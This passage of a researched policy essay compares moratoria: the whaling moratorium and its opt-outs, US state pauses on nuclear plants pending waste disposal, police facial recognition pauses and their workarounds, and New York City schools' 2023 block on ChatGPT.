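Iceland did not object in 1982, so it had to comply with the zero limit. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and founded another whaling organisation with Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation, a declaration that it accepted the treaty except for the zero limit. The Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* records that members voted 19 to 0 against accepting the reservation, while 16 others boycotted the vote because they thought it was illegal. Members then voted 18 to 16 to seat Iceland only as an observer.

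Iceland returned as a member in October 2002, again with a reservation, but this time it promised to allow no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while members were making progress on rules for inspecting whalers. If members completed those rules but did not lift the zero limit within a reasonable time, Iceland would consider itself free to hunt. The talks reached an impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

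Eighteen governments lodged objections to the reservation. Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the treaty, according to the Dutch government's database, Overheid.nl. The objecting governments had reason to worry about the precedent, because the 90-day deadline would mean little if any member could leave and rejoin without the rule it disliked.

### How many whales

| Country | How it escapes the zero limit | Recent catch |
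|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection, never withdrawn | 418 minke whales in 2026 |
| Iceland | Reservation, whose legality other members dispute | 93 fin whales in 2026 |
| Japan | Not a member since 2019 | 294 whales of three species in 2023 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by these three countries between 1986 and August 2024, in all their whaling, including whaling for research. That is about 1,100 a year, compared with more than 10,000 a year killed worldwide at the start of the 1980s.

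The pause does not account for the whole decline, because whales had become scarcer and demand for their meat was falling. Norway's government allowed its whalers to catch 1,641 minke whales in 2026, but they caught only about a quarter of that, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). Even in 2014, when the Norwegian catch reached 736, much of the meat went to Japan and some became animal feed, according to The Local.

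Iceland's whalers had a limit of 150 fin whales in 2026, but 34 of these had to come from waters off the east coast, too far to tow a carcass to the whaling station at Hvalfjörður. That left 116 within reach, and bad weather kept the boats in port for 25 of the season's 94 days (Skessuhorn, *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið*, 2026). Both countries could therefore catch more whales than they do, so lifting the pause would probably change little for them.

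### The reassessment of 1990

When the Commission set the limit at zero, it also wrote a kind of exit condition into the Schedule. It would keep the limit under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 it would assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of the limit. Members therefore had to consider lifting the pause by a set date, but no scientific finding would oblige them to lift it.

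In 1990 the Scientific Committee reported that some stocks could withstand hunting under quotas. Members declined to lift the pause until they had better procedures for managing a hunt. The committee had already begun work on the Revised Management Procedure, which would replace the 1975 formula. The procedure needs only an estimate of the number of whales, a record of past and present catches, and knowledge of which whales belong to the same stock. It sets a lower catch limit when the estimate is less certain, and a limit of zero if the stock appears to be below 54 per cent of its size before whaling. The scientists tested the procedure on whale populations over a hundred simulated years, and deliberately gave it bad data to see whether it still protected the whales.

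So the scientists had addressed the uncertainty that was the official reason for the pause. But in 1993 the Commission again put off adopting the method, and the chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never put it into practice. Before using it, members wanted rules to make sure that whalers obeyed the limits, with inspectors and observers on board. They negotiated for more than a decade over a Revised Management Scheme that would combine the method with these rules, but never agreed.

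The demand for inspection was reasonable, because no formula can protect whales if the catch figures are false. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed some 180,000 more whales than they had reported. But many of the governments asking for strict inspection would have opposed whaling under any system, so they had little reason to help complete one. Herzog and Parson think opponents presented objections that were largely about principle as concerns about risk, by criticising the committee's methods or pointing to the difficulty of enforcement.

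Another decision from 1994 supports this reading. That year the Commission accepted a method for hunting whales safely, but it also closed the Southern Ocean to commercial whaling "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there. The risk of extinction alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a rule that applies however numerous the whales become, though a cautious government might want one ocean as a reserve in case the method failed. The remarks in Congress show that the dispute over principle already existed in 1982. Better science gave people who feared for the whales' survival a reason to reconsider the pause, but it gave no such reason to people who thought killing whales was wrong.

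### Three-quarters to get in, three-quarters to get out

The zero limit is hard to remove because removal requires the same voting threshold that made it hard to adopt. If all 89 members of the Commission vote, lifting the pause takes 67 votes, so any 23 members can block it. A simple majority cannot change the catch limits. The zero limit therefore stayed in place in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary.

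If the 1982 decision had been set to lapse in 1990 unless members renewed it, a little over a quarter of the votes could have ended it by blocking renewal. Switzerland's parliament could extend its pause on genetically modified crops with an ordinary majority, which helps explain why the expiry date had so little effect there.

The threshold also makes it harder to add new protection for whales. Supporters have sought a sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, as taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) recounts, and failed again in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries used the same meeting, in Hobart, Tasmania, to propose a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*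 (2026).

Members came closest to a compromise in 2010, when the Commission's chair proposed a ten-year arrangement. Japan, Norway and Iceland would receive quotas below their current catches and put all their whaling under the Commission's control. Fewer whales would probably have died, but the Commission would have been approving commercial whaling again. Opponents included the California Coastal Commission, a state agency, which passed a resolution against the plan, *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). Members could not agree, and the whaling countries continued to set their own limits.

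### Did the opt-outs save the pause or hollow it out?

The seven members that voted against the moratorium in 1982 were too few to block it, so the right to object did not decide the vote. The right may have made some governments more willing to abstain, but nobody can show that. The evidence that it affected membership is stronger. Norway kept its objection and has stayed in the Commission. Iceland had no objection and left. Japan withdrew its objection, hunted whales under research permits for three decades, and then left too. Three countries are a small sample, but their choices suggest that removing an opt-out does not stop a determined member from whaling.

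The 44,000 whales killed are still a large exception to a limit of zero. Norway killed roughly two-fifths of them, by the Environmental Investigation Agency's figures. An objecting country also sets its own quotas and chooses its own controls. The agency says that since 2023 Norway has no longer required whaling boats to carry the "blue box" that used to monitor them. Japanese whalers killed most of the other whales, many of them under research permits. Those permits probably discredited the pause more than the right to object did, because Japan killed whales and sold the meat while formally observing the zero limit.

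The short deadline for objections limited the damage from opt-outs. A member that lost patience in 1995 or 2005 could no longer file an objection, and had to leave or find another pretext for whaling. Only three countries still openly permit commercial whaling, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026). If members could have opted out at any time, more of them might have done so whenever whale meat became profitable.

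The right to object seems to have helped the pause survive, but also to have made its exit condition less likely to be met. Norway can hunt while the zero limit stands, so it has less reason to make concessions to get the limit lifted, and the pause's supporters can keep the limit without stopping Norway. Neither side needs the inspection rules badly enough to finish them. Any further reduction in whaling is therefore more likely to come from decisions within the whaling countries. Iceland faced a renewed push for a permanent ban in September 2026, though its last active whaling company said it expected to survive (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*).

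## New nuclear power plants in American states: pauses tied to nuclear waste

From the 1970s, several American states paused new nuclear power plants until there was a federal solution to nuclear waste. This condition was outside the states' control, whereas members of the International Whaling Commission could lift their pause whenever enough of them agreed. There is still no federal solution, but six states have repealed their pauses.

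The waste is mostly spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities kept it in pools of water beside their reactors. They had built small pools because they expected to send the fuel away for reprocessing, which separates out the reusable part. Commercial reprocessing never became established in the United States, so the fuel piled up.

### California's condition

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, an initiative that would have barred new nuclear plants unless certain conditions were met, including a permanent way to dispose of their waste. State legislators had passed an alternative that would take effect only if the initiative failed.

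Under California law, the state's Energy Commission may not approve a new nuclear plant until it finds that a federal agency has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level waste. A related clause sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. Legislators exempted four reactors that utilities were already building.

A favourable finding would not end the pause at once, because either house of the legislature would have 100 legislative days to reject the finding. If one did and the Energy Commission repeated its finding, legislators could overrule it only by passing a statute. The Energy Commission has never made a favourable finding. In March 1978 it refused a request from three utilities to reconsider a negative one, according to a paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

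### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that federal law overrode the pause. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) noted that the result surprised many observers.

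Congress had given the federal government control of radiation safety and left states to decide whether they needed a power plant, what kind, and at what cost. The NRC had concluded that it could safely keep licensing reactors while the government looked for a way to dispose of the waste. A state that stopped construction because it thought the waste unsafe would be contradicting the NRC, and the court said such a pause would be invalid.

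California said its concern was economic. It argued that reactors might have to shut down if the pools filled up and the fuel had nowhere to go, and that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the government chose a method. The justices accepted this explanation without investigating whether it was sincere. They reasoned that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that a state could in any case turn down nuclear plants one by one on economic grounds. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state could refuse nuclear plants for any reason, including fear of a meltdown.

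States could therefore refuse new nuclear plants without disputing the federal government's judgement on safety. European Union members could later refuse genetically modified crops in much the same way, without disputing the EU's judgement on safety.

In April 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment to a nuclear waste bill declaring that the bill itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House left this language out after witnesses urged it not to interfere with the California case. Had the amendment become law, California's condition for lifting its pause might have been formally met while spent fuel remained in storage pools. An exit condition that depends on an outside body's approval carries this risk, because that body may approve for its own reasons.

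### Eleven versions of the condition

By 2006, eleven states required some finding about nuclear waste before anyone could build a nuclear plant, according to *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006), a memo for Wisconsin legislators. The wording of these laws varied a good deal.

| State | What the law required | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| California | A federally approved, demonstrated disposal method | Still in force |
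| Connecticut | Much the same | Partly lifted in 2022 and 2025 |
| Kentucky | Much the same | Repealed in 2017 |
| Illinois | Much the same, or the legislature's approval of the plant | Lifted for small reactors in 2023 and for large ones in 2026 |
| Wisconsin | A facility able to take all the state's high-level waste, and a plant that benefits ratepayers | Repealed in 2016 |
| West Virginia | A disposal facility that has operated for 24 months | Repealed in 2022 |
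| Montana | No reasonable chance of waste escaping, and a statewide vote | Repealed in 2021 |
| New Jersey | A safe disposal method that effectively removes the danger | Replaced in 2026 |
| Oregon | A licensed repository and a statewide vote | Still in force |
| Maine, Massachusetts | A working disposal facility and a statewide vote | Still in force |

California required only a method of waste disposal, so a successful demonstration with federal approval could have ended its pause years before any repository opened. West Virginia's pause would have lasted until two years after the repository opened. Montana also required that no law limit the damages people could claim after an accident. Federal law has limited them since 1957, so no developer could have met that condition, even if the waste problem had been solved.

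Other states paused without mentioning waste. Minnesota simply forbids new plants, while Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval.

None of the conditions requiring a repository or an approved disposal method has been met. A 1982 federal law required the government to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository, but Nevada fought the plan, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. *AB 2647*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources (2026), reports that no repository or reprocessing plant for commercial fuel has received a licence. An existing federal site takes only waste from defence work.

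### Six repeals

Early campaigns against these laws failed in six states, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans* (around the end of 2009). Wisconsin was the first to repeal its pause, on April 1, 2016, and it dropped the waste condition entirely. The sponsor, Kevin Petersen, argued that the lack of a repository no longer mattered because utilities could keep fuel in dry storage (Nuclear Engineering International). In dry storage, fuel that has cooled in a pool for some years is kept in sealed steel and concrete casks. Wisconsin also dropped its condition about ratepayers, which the bill's authors said duplicated other state law (FOX6's *Gov. Walker signs bill that lifts Wisconsin's ban on new nuclear plants*). Governor Scott Walker promised carbon-neutral power and jobs, although no major utility had approached the state about building a plant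 (Associated Press, 2016).

In 2017, Kentucky stopped requiring developers of nuclear plants to have a permanent means of waste disposal. They now need only an NRC-approved plan for storing the waste. The bill's sponsor represented Paducah, where a uranium enrichment plant had closed in 2013, and he wanted the coal-dependent state to have another source of power. Kentucky's legislators did not begin passing further nuclear laws until 2022, according to GAIN (2025), a federal programme that helps the nuclear industry.

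Montana dropped its waste condition and its statewide vote in 2021. Its legislators wanted a replacement for ageing coal plants, and ordered a study of putting small reactors at one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* links the repeals of this period to climate goals and to new reactor designs that were expected to be quicker to build. West Virginia, another coal state, repealed its whole law in 2022, and supporters hoped this would attract industry.

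Illinois lifted its pause in two steps. In August 2023 Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a full repeal, objecting that it would allow large reactors whose costs customers might have to cover. That December he signed a law that allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts, roughly a third the size of a typical large one. The waste condition still applied to anything bigger. Legislators voted to remove the rest of the pause in October 2025, and Pritzker signed the bill in January 2026. He also called for at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*. His plan for meeting the demand for electricity now included large reactors.

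New Jersey followed on April 8, 2026, replacing its disposal condition with a requirement for safe storage that complies with NRC rules (Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026)). A company can meet that requirement without waiting for Congress or Nevada. Governor Mikie Sherrill said the state needed more energy to bring down costs. In July she signed a second law, under which New Jersey will procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power (World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026)).

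Connecticut has kept its pause but allowed exceptions. In 2022 it exempted the site of its only working nuclear plant. Since 2025, communities have also been able to opt out of the pause by voting to host advanced reactors, although the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* calls this a right to "opt in".

### What decided when a pause ended

The federal government is responsible for providing a nuclear waste repository, so every state faced the same lack of one. That lack cannot explain why Wisconsin repealed its pause in 2016 and New Jersey in 2026, while Oregon has kept its own.

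Rising demand for electricity explains the latest repeals fairly well. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, points to demand from artificial intelligence, manufacturing and the switch to electric power. Tomich (2026), in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, adds that federal money for renewable energy was running out. But demand does not explain Wisconsin's repeal, because nobody was waiting to build a plant there. Republicans controlled the legislatures that passed the first four repeals, and Democrats controlled those that passed the two in 2026. Opinion had changed at different times in different places, partly because of worry about the climate, the decline of coal and hopes for small reactors.

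It is also unclear how much construction the pauses prevented. They probably prevented some in the 1970s, since a federal trial court found that the Californian utilities would revive their plans for more reactors if the restrictions were removed. Later there was little construction to prevent. Since the 1983 ruling, American utilities have started and finished only two large reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a state with no pause. Together they cost more than twice their original budget.

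The unmet condition still mattered because it kept the pause in place if legislators did nothing. Supporters of new plants had to get a bill through both houses and past the governor, while opponents could stop it at any one of those stages. In California, they have stopped such bills at the same stage every time.

### California keeps its pause

Between 2007 and April 2026, seven bills to repeal California's pause or exempt some reactors from it failed in the Assembly's Natural Resources Committee. The last, which would have exempted very small reactors, failed on April 6, 2026. Another bill, AB 2647, would have exempted designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005. Its author, Lisa Calderon, replaced the exemption with a request for a study before the committee voted.

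That version became law on September 30, 2026, and gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028, to assess what new nuclear plants could contribute (CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026)). In arguing for the study, Calderon said that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 plans for clean electricity because of the pause (quoted in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026)). Legislators therefore lacked an estimate of what the pause was costing or saving the state. The new law lets the agencies evaluate new nuclear plants while the pause on building them continues.

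Although California has paused new nuclear plants, in 2022 its legislators allowed Diablo Canyon, the state's last working nuclear plant, to run for up to five more years. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, doubts that lifting the pause would lead to new plants. He said in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no power company in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building a plant at such a high cost.

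### Was the condition meant to be met?

Critics suspect that these laws were bans in disguise. Nuclear News describes New Jersey's old condition as one that "could not be met". Montana's law gives this suspicion some support, since its clause on damages contradicted federal law from the start. California's condition also grew out of a campaign against nuclear power, and some of its defenders have opposed the means of meeting it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supports California's pause and also fought the waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

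In 1976, California's condition looked possible to meet. Federal officials had long promised a solution for nuclear waste, and six years later Congress set a date for one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which wants the pauses lifted, accepts that states designed most of them as temporary safeguards. Finland has since built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, so the main obstacle in the United States has been political. California's condition probably became unreachable more because of federal failure than because of how the state wrote it.

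The law's defenders say this failure proves them right. In the Sierra Club article *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, Christie (2026) argues that the government had let the industry build first and deal with the waste later, and that California merely corrected the order. Dave Kraft, who directs a campaign group in Chicago, compared building reactors without a repository to building "a new Sears Tower without bathrooms".

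Dry storage weakens part of this case. California's economic argument before the Supreme Court was that full storage pools would force reactors to close, and casks have largely removed that danger. Costs remain uncertain, however, because somebody must guard and maintain the casks until a repository opens, and Californians have already paid billions of dollars towards one that does not exist. A legislator could reasonably conclude either that the condition had become obsolete or that it was still needed.

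California's law did not say what should happen if the federal government failed to act, so it never required legislators to decide whether to keep the pause. An expiry date would have required that decision, as it did in Switzerland, though the Swiss parliament renewed its pause every time. In California the question came up only when someone introduced a bill, and a single committee could then stop the bill.

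## Police facial recognition: pauses by companies and cities

Police mostly use facial recognition to identify a person in a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Between 2019 and 2021, three large technology companies and a number of American cities and states stopped this use, wholly or in part. Amazon's and Microsoft's pauses were still in force in 2026, but California, Virginia and New Orleans had loosened their restrictions by January 2023.

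### How a search works and how often it fails

The software turns the photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It compares this template with those of known people, such as everyone in a mug-shot database, and gives each comparison a score. People whose scores are above a threshold go on a candidate list. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its software warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that two faces match. An examiner is supposed to check the candidates, and detectives to look for other evidence.

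A search can miss a person who is in the database (a false negative) or list somebody else (a false positive). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses. False positives add up quickly when cameras scan crowds. If one search in 1,000 wrongly named someone and a city's cameras scanned 50,000 passers-by a day, police would get about 50 false alerts daily, even if nobody on their watch list passed a camera.

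Two tests in 2018 drew attention to such errors. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for almost 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, figures that Consumer Reports later cited. Guessing sex is a different task from matching faces, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the same year. Amazon's software, Rekognition, matched photographs of 28 members of Congress to other people's mug shots, according to Fortune (2020). Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low for police work, but the ACLU had used the default setting, which a careless police department could also have used.

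In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a much larger study, which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, false positives were most common for African American women, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

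Those results are now out of date. In NIST's current tests, the best algorithms miss the right person in well under 1 per cent of searches through 12 million mug shots. In his slides, NIST's Patrick Grother describes the gains up to 2026 as broad and durable, but lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. Error rates still vary by age, sex and race, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the differences for each algorithm.

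Mug shots are also easier to match than the blurred frames from ceiling cameras that police often start with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. Better software makes bad matches rarer, but officers still have to check the matches it produces.

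### Three companies stop in one week

IBM acted first, on June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. In a letter to Congress, IBM (2020) announced that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. It set no date or condition for returning to the business, so this was a withdrawal rather than a pause.

The words "general purpose" did not rule out custom work. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system to match fingerprints, and later faces, for immigration officials and police. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM defended the system by saying it searches a database of photographs, cannot take in video and is not used for mass surveillance. But in September 2020 IBM had said that comparing one face against many was the type of facial recognition most likely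 to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition on June 10, 2020. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The extended pause had no end date or condition for lifting it.

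Amazon's pause was also narrower than its announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the change through archived copies of Amazon's terms of service, which by June 26, 2020 limited the pause to criminal investigations. The limit was still there in May 2026, when the terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, barred "police departments" from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people.

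It is unclear how Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition applies to federal agencies. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using the software to review images for things like weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that Rekognition does many things besides compare faces and that nothing suggested a breach of the pause. The U.S. Marshals Service has since considered using it to spot duplicate records of prisoners, which does involve comparing faces. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* could not establish whether the pause covers that use. In Britain, a former employee alleges in a lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police there, but Amazon says it has kept its word (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

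Microsoft promised on June 11 not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had strong regulation "grounded in human rights". It was still waiting for that regulation in June 2026. Microsoft also forbids police anywhere in the world to use its software for real-time recognition on body cameras or dashboard cameras. It still allows some other official uses. For example, a court or law enforcement agency not covered by the American ban may use the software to help identify a suspect already in custody, if the law specifically authorises it.

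These pauses had little effect on what police could do. Microsoft said at the time that it had no American police departments as customers for the technology. Police could also buy from specialist suppliers that had not paused. One is Clearview AI, which has copied billions of photographs from the internet and whose users include the Marshals Service. Another is IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests. Because police had other suppliers, the pauses put little pressure on Congress to pass the law that Amazon and Microsoft wanted.

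### San Francisco's ban, and asking a neighbour to search

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition. The ordinance had no expiry date or exit condition, so it was a ban rather than a pause. It also barred departments from using information that someone else had obtained with the technology. The city had to amend the ordinance within months because it had accidentally outlawed city-owned phones that unlock by recognising a face.

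Police who are barred from running facial recognition searches can still ask agencies that are allowed to run them. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The department said the requests had broken the ordinance and that it had not authorised them, but the city imposed no penalty on it. In Austin, Texas, where the council restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring police department, and some appeared to include matches.

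These are minimum figures, since they include only recorded requests. They are also small for cities of this size, so the bans may have prevented many more searches than officers outsourced. San Francisco had tried to prevent this outsourcing by banning the results as well as the software, but it could not control agencies outside the city, and it depended on its own police to report their breaches.

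### California lets its pause lapse

California's pause was much narrower. From January 1, 2020, police could not use facial recognition on body cameras or their footage, but they could still run searches on images from other sources. Phil Ting, the state legislator who wrote the law, was one of 26 Californian lawmakers whom Rekognition had wrongly matched to mug shots in another ACLU test. He had first proposed a permanent ban, but the final version expired after three years.

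The pause lapsed on January 1, 2023, because supporters lacked the votes to keep it. A bill to make it permanent had failed in the state senate in 2022. No study had concluded that face matching on body cameras was now safe, and no new rules replaced the pause. Supporters tried again in 2023 with a bill for another temporary pause, and Ting proposed a bill to stop officers from making arrests based on a match alone, but both bills failed.

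Switzerland's pause on genetically modified crops continued past its expiry dates because its supporters kept a majority in parliament. In California, police organisations opposed the state's pause, and crime had become a bigger political issue by 2022.

The lapse probably changed little at first, because Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to add face matching to them. There was some demand for the technology. Microsoft has said that it refused a Californian police department's request for real-time recognition on body and dashboard cameras (Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). Microsoft's restriction on such cameras remains in place, although the state's has ended.

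### Virginia replaces its pause after a year

Virginia paused police use of facial recognition by default from July 2021, barring local and campus police from buying or using it unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. The state police were exempt. In 2022 the legislature passed a general authorisation, which took effect that July. Supporters argued that the technology helped solve crimes and had become more accurate.

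Unlike California, Virginia put detailed rules in place of its pause:

- Police may use the technology only for listed purposes, such as identifying a crime suspect, a victim or a body.
- NIST must have tested the algorithm and found at least 98 per cent accuracy, with little variation between demographic groups.
- Police may not use it to follow an identified person through public places in real time.
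- They may not cite a match as probable cause in an application for a warrant, though a match may help to clear a suspect.
- Departments must keep records of their searches and publish yearly figures.

The 98 per cent standard refers to true positives, or how often the software finds the right person. Wrongful arrests begin with false positives, so the rule about warrants does more to prevent wrongful arrests. But an officer can still treat a match as a lead, show the candidate's photograph to a witness and cite the witness's identification instead of the match. If the software has picked out a close lookalike, the witness may well make the same mistake.

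### New Orleans bans, permits and then overlooks its own rules

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that police use of the technology had come to light a month earlier, after years of denials. State and federal agencies had been running the software for the department, so the city could say that it did not own any.

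In July 2022, with the city's murder rate among the highest in the country, the council relaxed the ban at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell. Police investigating violent crimes could now seek a match from a still image. They had to send the image to trained examiners at a state centre and report each use to the council, and they could not ask outside providers for alerts. The new ordinance still banned using the technology for surveillance.

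Politico reported that the state centre completed 15 permitted searches between October 2022 and August 2023. Six returned a match, three of those matches were wrong, and police made one arrest.

Officers meanwhile had access to a faster system from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. The non-profit operates about 5,000 cameras in New Orleans, of which more than 200 could recognise faces. From early 2023 it sent live alerts to officers' phones whenever a camera detected someone on its watch list. At least 34 arrests followed, and police reported none of these uses to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Lagarde says he was open about the system from the start (Michigan Public (2025)).

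Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably violated the ordinance. She then asked the council to change it, citing the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January and the escape of ten prisoners in May, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The escape supports her request better than the attack does. Project NOLA identified two of the prisoners in the French Quarter within minutes of hearing about the escape, and police soon caught both, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*. The same report says that officers investigating the January attack used camera footage to trace the attacker's movements and confirm that he had acted alone, which they could have done without live alerts.

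Oliver Thomas, the sponsor of a proposed ordinance to authorise the live system, withdrew it in August 2025 while running for mayor. His campaign said the ordinance needed further study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). The 2022 rules therefore stayed in place, and the suspension officially continued.

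Emails obtained by a privacy researcher suggest that some officers ignored it. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports that they were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so he could look for suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending such requests was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which wants the system shut down, and his evidence ends in November 2025. The department's answer resembles the city's position before 2020, when police also had someone else do the searches.

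### What better accuracy does not settle

Civil-liberties groups objected that police facial recognition would misidentify people, particularly Black people, and that it would let governments track everybody. More accurate software only partly addresses the first objection, and it makes tracking more effective. Stanley points out that an operator of Project NOLA's cameras can enter a face and retrieve every recorded appearance of that person over the past 30 days. Such a search could reveal that someone attended a protest or visited a clinic.

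Police reply that they want to find suspects in serious crimes, and that a delay can let a dangerous person escape. That is a reasonable argument for searching for a match to a photograph after a shooting, which Virginia and New Orleans now allow. Scanning everyone who walks down a street is harder to justify, and both places prohibit or restrict it. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, Kirkpatrick has said she would support a live system run by the city, with limits on its use and without Project NOLA. The council could inspect such a system and the public could request its records, but the council would still depend on the police to report their searches, as it did in 2022.

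## ChatGPT in 2023: New York City's schools and Italy's regulator

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, on November 30, 2022. Within four months, New York City's school system had blocked it over worries about learning and cheating, and Italy's data protection authority had forced it offline in Italy over worries about personal data. By the end of May 2023, it was running again in Italy, and New York's schools chancellor had renounced the block.

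### New York's restricted list

The city's Department of Education blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in December 2022, and the block became public in early January. Jenna Lyle, a department spokeswoman, said schools had asked for it, according to Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*. She argued that the chatbot could give quick answers but "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". The department announced no end date and no condition for lifting the block.

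Schools could ask for an exception. David Banks, the chancellor who ran the school system, explained the process in a May 2023 essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard. Now, we're determined to embrace its potential*. The department had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites, along with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and schools had to request access to these sites for their staff and students. Officials had described the exception more narrowly in January. One told the education news site Chalkbeat that schools could request access if they planned to study the technology behind the chatbot, and Lyle described the access as temporary.

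The block was therefore a default pause, but schools could ask permission to be exempted. Banks did not say how many schools had asked or how many requests the department had granted, so it is unclear how much the exception mattered. He conceded that the listing had signalled "fear and risk", which may have discouraged some principals from asking.

### The chancellor changes his mind

Banks was already wavering in February. In a television interview reported in City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023), he said that emerging technologies can make school officials "a little concerned" and that the department needed to find the right guardrails. In his May essay, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives.

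Banks had consulted technology companies and the city's own teachers. His main example was a middle school in Queens where students asked ChatGPT questions and checked its answers, while teachers tried using AI to plan lessons and grade papers. Leigh Ann DeLyser, who runs a non-profit that promotes computer science teaching, said that seeing the technology work in one school had given the school system's leaders confidence (Klein, 2023, *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*). Banks did not say how the Queens school got access. If it used the exception, the exception helped to end the pause by letting one school try ChatGPT while the pause was still in place.

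One school's experience is weak evidence for a policy covering the country's largest school system, and Banks cited no data on cheating or on what students learned. He called the initial caution justified but did not say that anyone had since addressed the reasons for it.

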